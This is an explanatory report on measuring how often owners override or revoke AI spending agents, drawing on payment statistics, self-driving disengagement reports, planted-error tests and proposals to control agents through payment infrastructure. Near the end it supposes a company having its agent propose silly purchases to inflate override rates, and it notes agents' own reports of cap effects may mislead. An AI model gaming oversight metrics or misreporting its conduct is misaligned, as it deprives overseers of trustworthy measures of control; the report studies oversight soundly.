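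The log field for who or what intervened needs a fixed list of options, such as the owner, an employee, a reviewing AI model, a wallet's limit, a bank's fraud check or the merchant. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automatic reviewer blocked more than six times as many commands as the human testers refused. If a log recorded only "blocked", readers could easily attribute the software's interventions to owners.

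### Why no company sees the whole purchase

In the ink example, the agent provider knows what the owner asked for and what the agent ordered, but it may never learn that the owner cancelled on the shop's website. The shop knows about the cancellation but not the limits in the mandate. The card issuer sees a $48 charge and a refund, but may not know what the charge was for or that an agent was involved. If the owner had instead refused the order when the agent proposed it, only the agent provider would know.

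An advertising platform has more information, because it records the budget, the goal, the bids and the changes to settings in one system. But those records don't show whether an advertiser paused a campaign because the clicks were worthless or because the product was out of stock.

Indian payment statistics show how much the figures depend on where they are measured. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's main digital payment network. UPI's AutoPay feature lets customers grant standing permission for recurring payments, such as subscriptions and insurance premiums. NPCI's *Ecosystem Statistics* gives separate figures for three groups of banks on attempts to collect these payments. Adding up the figures for the banks listed for September 2024 gives these totals.

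| Whose records | Attempts | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks holding the payers' accounts | 471 million | 120 million | 25.5% |
| Banks behind the payers' apps | 129 million | 121 million | 94% |
| Banks serving the payees | 121 million | 120 million | 99.9% |

All three groups recorded roughly the same number of successful payments but very different numbers of failures. The banks holding the payers' accounts declined about 350 million attempts, most of which do not appear in the other two sets of records. An analyst who had only the payees' records would conclude that payments almost never fail.

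To combine such records, the companies need a shared reference number for each mandate and each purchase. The signed mandates and receipts in Google's AP2 could provide one, but someone would still have to collect and join the records.

### Stops and endings that look alike

Even a complete log can overstate human control if it records automatic cancellations and owners' decisions under one heading. The newspaper Business Standard reported that AutoPay revocations had reached 20 million a month by September 2025 and linked them to low customer balances. IBS Intelligence describes a rule under which the system automatically cancels a mandate if a payment and up to three retries fail. Mint reported industry experts' complaints that failed payments were causing involuntary cancellations of subscriptions. Many of the 20 million revocations may therefore have occurred because customers ran out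 of money, without any decision by them to cancel.

The figure also lacks a denominator, the number of mandates in force. Twenty million revocations would mean a monthly revocation rate of 10% if there were 200 million mandates, but only 2% if there were a billion.

It is also hard to count how often caps work. NPCI's category of "business decline" combines payments that exceed a limit with payments that fail because the account is empty, so analysts cannot use it for this count. A cap may also work without blocking a payment. An AI agent told that it may spend $200 on shoes may never try to buy a $250 pair, and the log will then contain no blocked purchase. An analyst could look for purchases that bunch just below the limit, or ask the agent to record each time the cap changed its plan, though the second method relies on the agent's own reports.

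Merchants end mandates too. NPCI complained in a circular that when merchants delete a mandate only in their own systems, it still appears as active in the customer's app. A count based on app data would therefore treat a mandate the merchant had ended as one the customer had chosen to keep.

Some mandates lapse without the owner noticing. The log should record whether the owner received a warning and whether they granted a new mandate soon afterwards. An owner who restores a lapsed mandate within a few days probably wanted it. An owner who doesn't restore it may have been glad it ended or may have forgotten it existed.

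Owners with several agents complicate the count further. Someone with five agents may revoke all five mandates after one bad purchase, so one decision counts as five revocations. Another owner may revoke one mandate and give the same budget to a competing provider's agent. The first provider loses a customer, but the owner delegates as much as before.

### Mandates that are still running

When a study ends, many mandates will still be in force, and some of their owners will revoke them later. Suppose 500 owners granted mandates two months ago and another 500 did so one month ago. In each group, 15 owners revoked in the first month, and 24 of the 485 remaining owners in the older group revoked in the second. Dividing all 54 revocations by 1,000 gives 5.4%, which understates the two-month revocation rate because half of the mandates have not yet had a second month.

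The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, avoids this by counting only the mandates that owners could have revoked in each month:

- In the first month, owners revoked 30 of 1,000, so 97% survived.
- In the second month, owners revoked 24 of 485, so 95.1% of those survived.
- Over two months, 0.97 × 0.951 ≈ 92.2% survived, and owners revoked 7.8%.

The method can also set aside mandates that expired, but this requires assuming that their owners would otherwise have behaved like everyone else. That is doubtful if distrustful owners choose short expiry dates. A study should therefore also report the share of mandates that ended in each way.

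Latency figures can also mislead if they cover only the purchases that owners stopped. Suppose an agent makes 100 unwanted purchases, and owners stop 30 within an hour, stop 10 more within a day, and never stop the other 60. The median latency among the interventions is less than an hour, even though owners never stopped most of the purchases. It is more honest to report that owners stopped 30% within an hour and 40% within a day, which requires knowing about the 60 that went through.

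### How many owners a study needs

The usual formula for estimating a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating an override rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 9,500 actions (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002²), which a busy platform could gather in minutes.

However, the formula assumes that actions are independent, and actions from the same owner tend to be correlated. A suspicious owner may block dozens of purchases while another blocks none. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of actions per owner and *ρ* measures how similar one owner's actions are, from 0 (no more alike than different owners' actions) to 1 (identical). The table uses *ρ* = 0.05, which is a guess because nobody has published a value for AI agents.

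| Purchases recorded per owner | Purchases needed | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 50 | 33,000 | 660 |
| 500 | 247,000 | 490 |

Recording ten times as many purchases per owner reduces the number of owners needed only from 660 to 490, and recording even more would not bring it below about 475. A million purchases by 50 enthusiasts would therefore be less informative than 33,000 by 660 ordinary customers.

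The catch rate is much harder to measure. To estimate a catch rate of 80% to within five points, a researcher needs about 246 unwanted purchases, before any allowance for clustering. If 1% of purchases are unwanted, owners would have to review about 24,600 to find that many. At 30 seconds each, the review would take about 205 hours in total, and owners would have to remember what they wanted at the time of each purchase.

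### Why California is moving away from counting takeovers

Self-driving cars provide the best-known public record of people overriding machines. Since 2014, California has required companies testing these cars on its roads to report "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. A driver who took over to stop for coffee would not count, so companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary. A company reporting overrides of a shopping agent would have to make the same judgment if it counted only "justified" ones, and it would have a clear conflict of interest in doing so.

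The most recent annual reports cover more than 9 million miles of testing between December 2024 and November 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. If one company drives a million miles on quiet motorways with ten disengagements, and another drives 100,000 miles in a city centre with 20, the second has twenty times the disengagement rate, perhaps only because of the roads. A cautious safety driver also raises the rate, and a company could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel.

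California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars leave out simulations, private roads, other states and, most importantly, cars operating under deployment permits. The state therefore counted interventions while companies were testing their cars but not after they moved to commercial service. A record of AI agents' spending would have the same gap if it covered only trials, or only customers who approve each purchase.

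California adopted new rules in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with wider crash reporting and data on miles travelled. The February proposal defined hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Sensors can detect this without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary, and the rule covers cars with no safety driver.

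Spending agents have rough equivalents of hard braking, such as duplicate orders, returns, disputed payments and attempts to exceed a limit. These would make good safety statistics, but they would not replace a count of overrides. Hard braking helps show how well a car drives, which is mainly what California's regulator wants to know. Whether a person can still take over is a separate question, so a regulator worried about human control of spending would need to collect both kinds of data.

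### Payment, advertising and banking records

India nearly has the right records for recurring payments. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* consolidated the country's rules on electronic mandates. Card issuers and other payment providers must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, according to Conventus Law's *RBI's Digital Payments E-Mandate Framework 2026*. The notice gives the merchant, amount, time, reason and mandate number, and the customer can skip that payment or withdraw the whole mandate.

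An issuer that follows these rules has nearly everything it needs to calculate an override rate. Every payment comes with a timed alert and at least a day in which to act, so the denominator is clear, and skipping a payment is distinct from revoking the mandate. But intervening is harder than doing nothing, because the customer must pass an extra identity check to stop a payment that could go through without one. The check does keep strangers from cancelling someone's insurance.

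None of this appears in the public figures. Dataful, which republishes Indian official data, lists only the total, approved and declined volumes for AutoPay, up to 2025–26. The National Automated Clearing House, India's other large system for recurring debits, publishes figures on rejected mandates. Their share rose from 28% in 2017–18 to 55% in the year to November 2025, according to Factly's *NACH E-Mandates Scale Up, But Rejections Rise*. A rejected mandate never comes into force, so that share doesn't measure how often owners change their minds.

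Indian revocation counts would also depend on how easily customers can find the option to cancel. Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* reports complaints from customers who had trouble cancelling. NPCI is now building a single view of a customer's mandates across payment apps, according to Angel One's *NPCI Plans Unified E-Mandate Tracking Feature Across All UPI Payment Apps* (2026). Customers would still have to go to the original app to cancel, pause or change a mandate.

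Google's advertising records show more clearly who intervened. Its API gives the time of each change, the user's email address and the old and new values, and shows whether the change was made by hand or by a script, an automated rule or an automatically applied recommendation. However, a query covers only the past 30 days, and the history lists changes to settings, not the millions of bids that the advertiser could have objected to. Only Google, the advertiser and the advertiser's representatives can see the history.

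Open banking, which lets customers share bank data with other companies, offers a useful precedent for counting lapsed and withdrawn permissions separately. Australia's technical standards require banks to give the competition regulator separate counts of permissions that customers revoked and permissions that expired. In Britain, customers can withdraw consent through the company using their data or cut off its access through their bank, so neither the company nor the bank necessarily has a full count of withdrawals. Britain's regularly published figures mainly cover users, payments and data requests, and do not appear to include withdrawals.

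### Could regulators require the data?

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton, who works on payment operations at the Bank of England, proposes using the payment system to govern AI agents. Denton argues that an agent needs money to do much in the world, such as hire people or rent computers. Most money moves through a few banks, card networks and payment companies, which can see transactions and block them. Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering, and could use them to control agents without shutting down the AI model itself.

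Denton suggests that regulators could:

- require people to register wallets controlled by agents;
- manage more closely the software connections through which agents reach payment systems;
- restrict what the wallets can pay for, or how much and how often;
- flag unusual payments and refer them to someone for review;
- prepare powers to cut off agents in dangerous situations.

He calls this "reversible unhobbling", because authorities could give an agent access to money and later revoke that access. The proposal reflects his own views, not the Bank's. It is more about control than measurement, but registering wallets would solve a large part of the measurement problem, because researchers could count agents' payments separately from people's and track each mandate until it ends.

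Denton partly acknowledges the proposal's limits. Agents could pay each other in cryptocurrency, although he expects regulators to keep some influence where people exchange it for ordinary money. A payment network also can't detect whether the owner wanted the purchase. And a record that combined stops by banks and regulators with stops by owners could show frequent human intervention even if owners no longer intervened.

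India may be the first large country to test some of these ideas. NPCI has been developing a protocol for registering, verifying and authorising AI agents on UPI. It was due to launch the protocol in September 2026 but put it on hold while awaiting regulatory clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The newspaper's sources expect several months of work on user protection and on liability for agents that go wrong. The delay would be a good time to add a field that records who ended each mandate and why, because adding it will be much harder once dozens of apps have built their own versions.

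The European Union's AI Act already contains logging duties, but they will help less than one might expect. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life insurance, but not ordinary shopping agents. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on that list.)

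The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it, but it does not require anyone to count how often they do. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who checked the result. A similar entry in the logs of spending agents would make it much easier to distinguish human interventions from automatic ones.

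### Three tests of contentment

Better logs would still not separate contented owners from inattentive ones, but three experiments could help.

Airports insert fictional images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. A shopping service could plant harmless errors in the same way, by showing an owner a pending order for the wrong size or a duplicate of last week's delivery, without sending it to any shop. Owners would agree in advance to occasional tests, and the service would reveal each one afterwards.

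The share of planted errors that owners stop is a direct estimate of the catch rate, and a sample of about 385 owners with one error each would measure it to within five percentage points. Dividing the ordinary override rate by the catch rate then gives an estimate of the share of real purchases that are unwanted, assuming owners never block good purchases by mistake. For example, if owners override 0.81% of real purchases and catch 27% of planted errors, about 3% of real purchases are unwanted (0.81 / 27).

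That calculation works only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones. They should also be rare. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues published in 2005, people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Planting an error every day would probably make owners more watchful than usual.

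Requiring a random group of owners to renew their mandates reproduces what happens when a bank replaces a payment card. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen mandates end unless their owners renew them, and 200 lapse. Over the next two months, 50 of those owners grant a new mandate, which leaves 150 ended. In a comparison group of 1,000 that continues as usual, owners revoke 40. The renewal requirement has therefore ended an extra 110 mandates, or 11% of the group, that owners did not bother to restore.

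Not all of those 110 were unwanted, because renewing takes effort too. To reduce this problem, the service could ask another group to choose between equally prominent "keep" and "end" options the next time they open the app. Either way, the experiment should leave out payments such as insurance premiums, where an accidental lapse could ruin someone.

A study could test whether easier cancellation leads to more revocations by giving a randomly chosen half of owners a one-tap cancel button in every purchase alert and leaving the rest with the existing menus. It would need about 3,800 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the monthly revocation rate from 2% to 3%. NPCI could run a similar study by introducing its single view of mandates to randomly chosen customers first.

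The tests are most informative together, because inattention and effort produce different patterns.

| Test | If owners are content | If effort deters them | If they are not paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | They stop most costly ones | They open the alert but rarely act | They rarely open the alert |
| Required renewal | Most renew | Many let the mandate lapse | Many lapse, and some owners are surprised later |
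| Easier cancellation | Few leave | Many leave | Few leave unless something draws their attention |

Real groups will contain all three kinds of owner, so the results will usually be a mixture. A service could still estimate the proportions by randomly assigning owners to different tests, much as Heiss and colleagues used people who lost their insurance plans to learn about those who kept them.

### Privacy, cost and managed numbers

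A full record of what someone's agent buys could reveal an illness, a religion or an affair. Removing names is not enough to protect their privacy. In a 2015 study of card records from 1.1 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and his colleagues found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

For most purposes, companies could report totals by purchase size and mandate age instead of individual records, adding a small random error to protect individuals. If a company had 100 overrides in 10,000 purchases, an error of ten overrides either way would change the reported rate from 1% to 0.9% or 1.1%. With 10,000 overrides in a million purchases, the same error would hardly matter, so this protection mainly makes figures from small firms less useful.

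Researchers cannot tell from separate companies' totals whether the same owner blocked a purchase in one place and got a refund in another. They could if a panel of volunteers let them link their records. By the earlier calculation, 660 owners might be enough to estimate the basic rate. A panel would also be much cheaper than a universal database, since most of the expense is in asking people which purchases they wanted. However, volunteers are likely to be more attentive than average, so researchers would need to check the panel's override rate against the companies' totals.

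Companies would have reason to manipulate any number they had to publish. If owners revoke 2% of active mandates each month, a company that grants one-year mandates will report a revocation rate of 21.5%. If it replaces each mandate with a new one every month, it can report 2% with no change in customer behavior. A company that wanted a higher override rate, to show how much control its customers have, could have its agent propose silly purchases for them to reject.

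A minimum or maximum override rate would therefore be a bad legal requirement. Regulators could make manipulation harder by fixing the definitions and requiring several figures at once, including the monthly hazard, the overridden share by value, how mandates ended, and how long owners took to stop planted errors. An outside body should plant those errors, at times and in forms the company cannot predict, because a company that chose its own could pick errors that every owner would notice.
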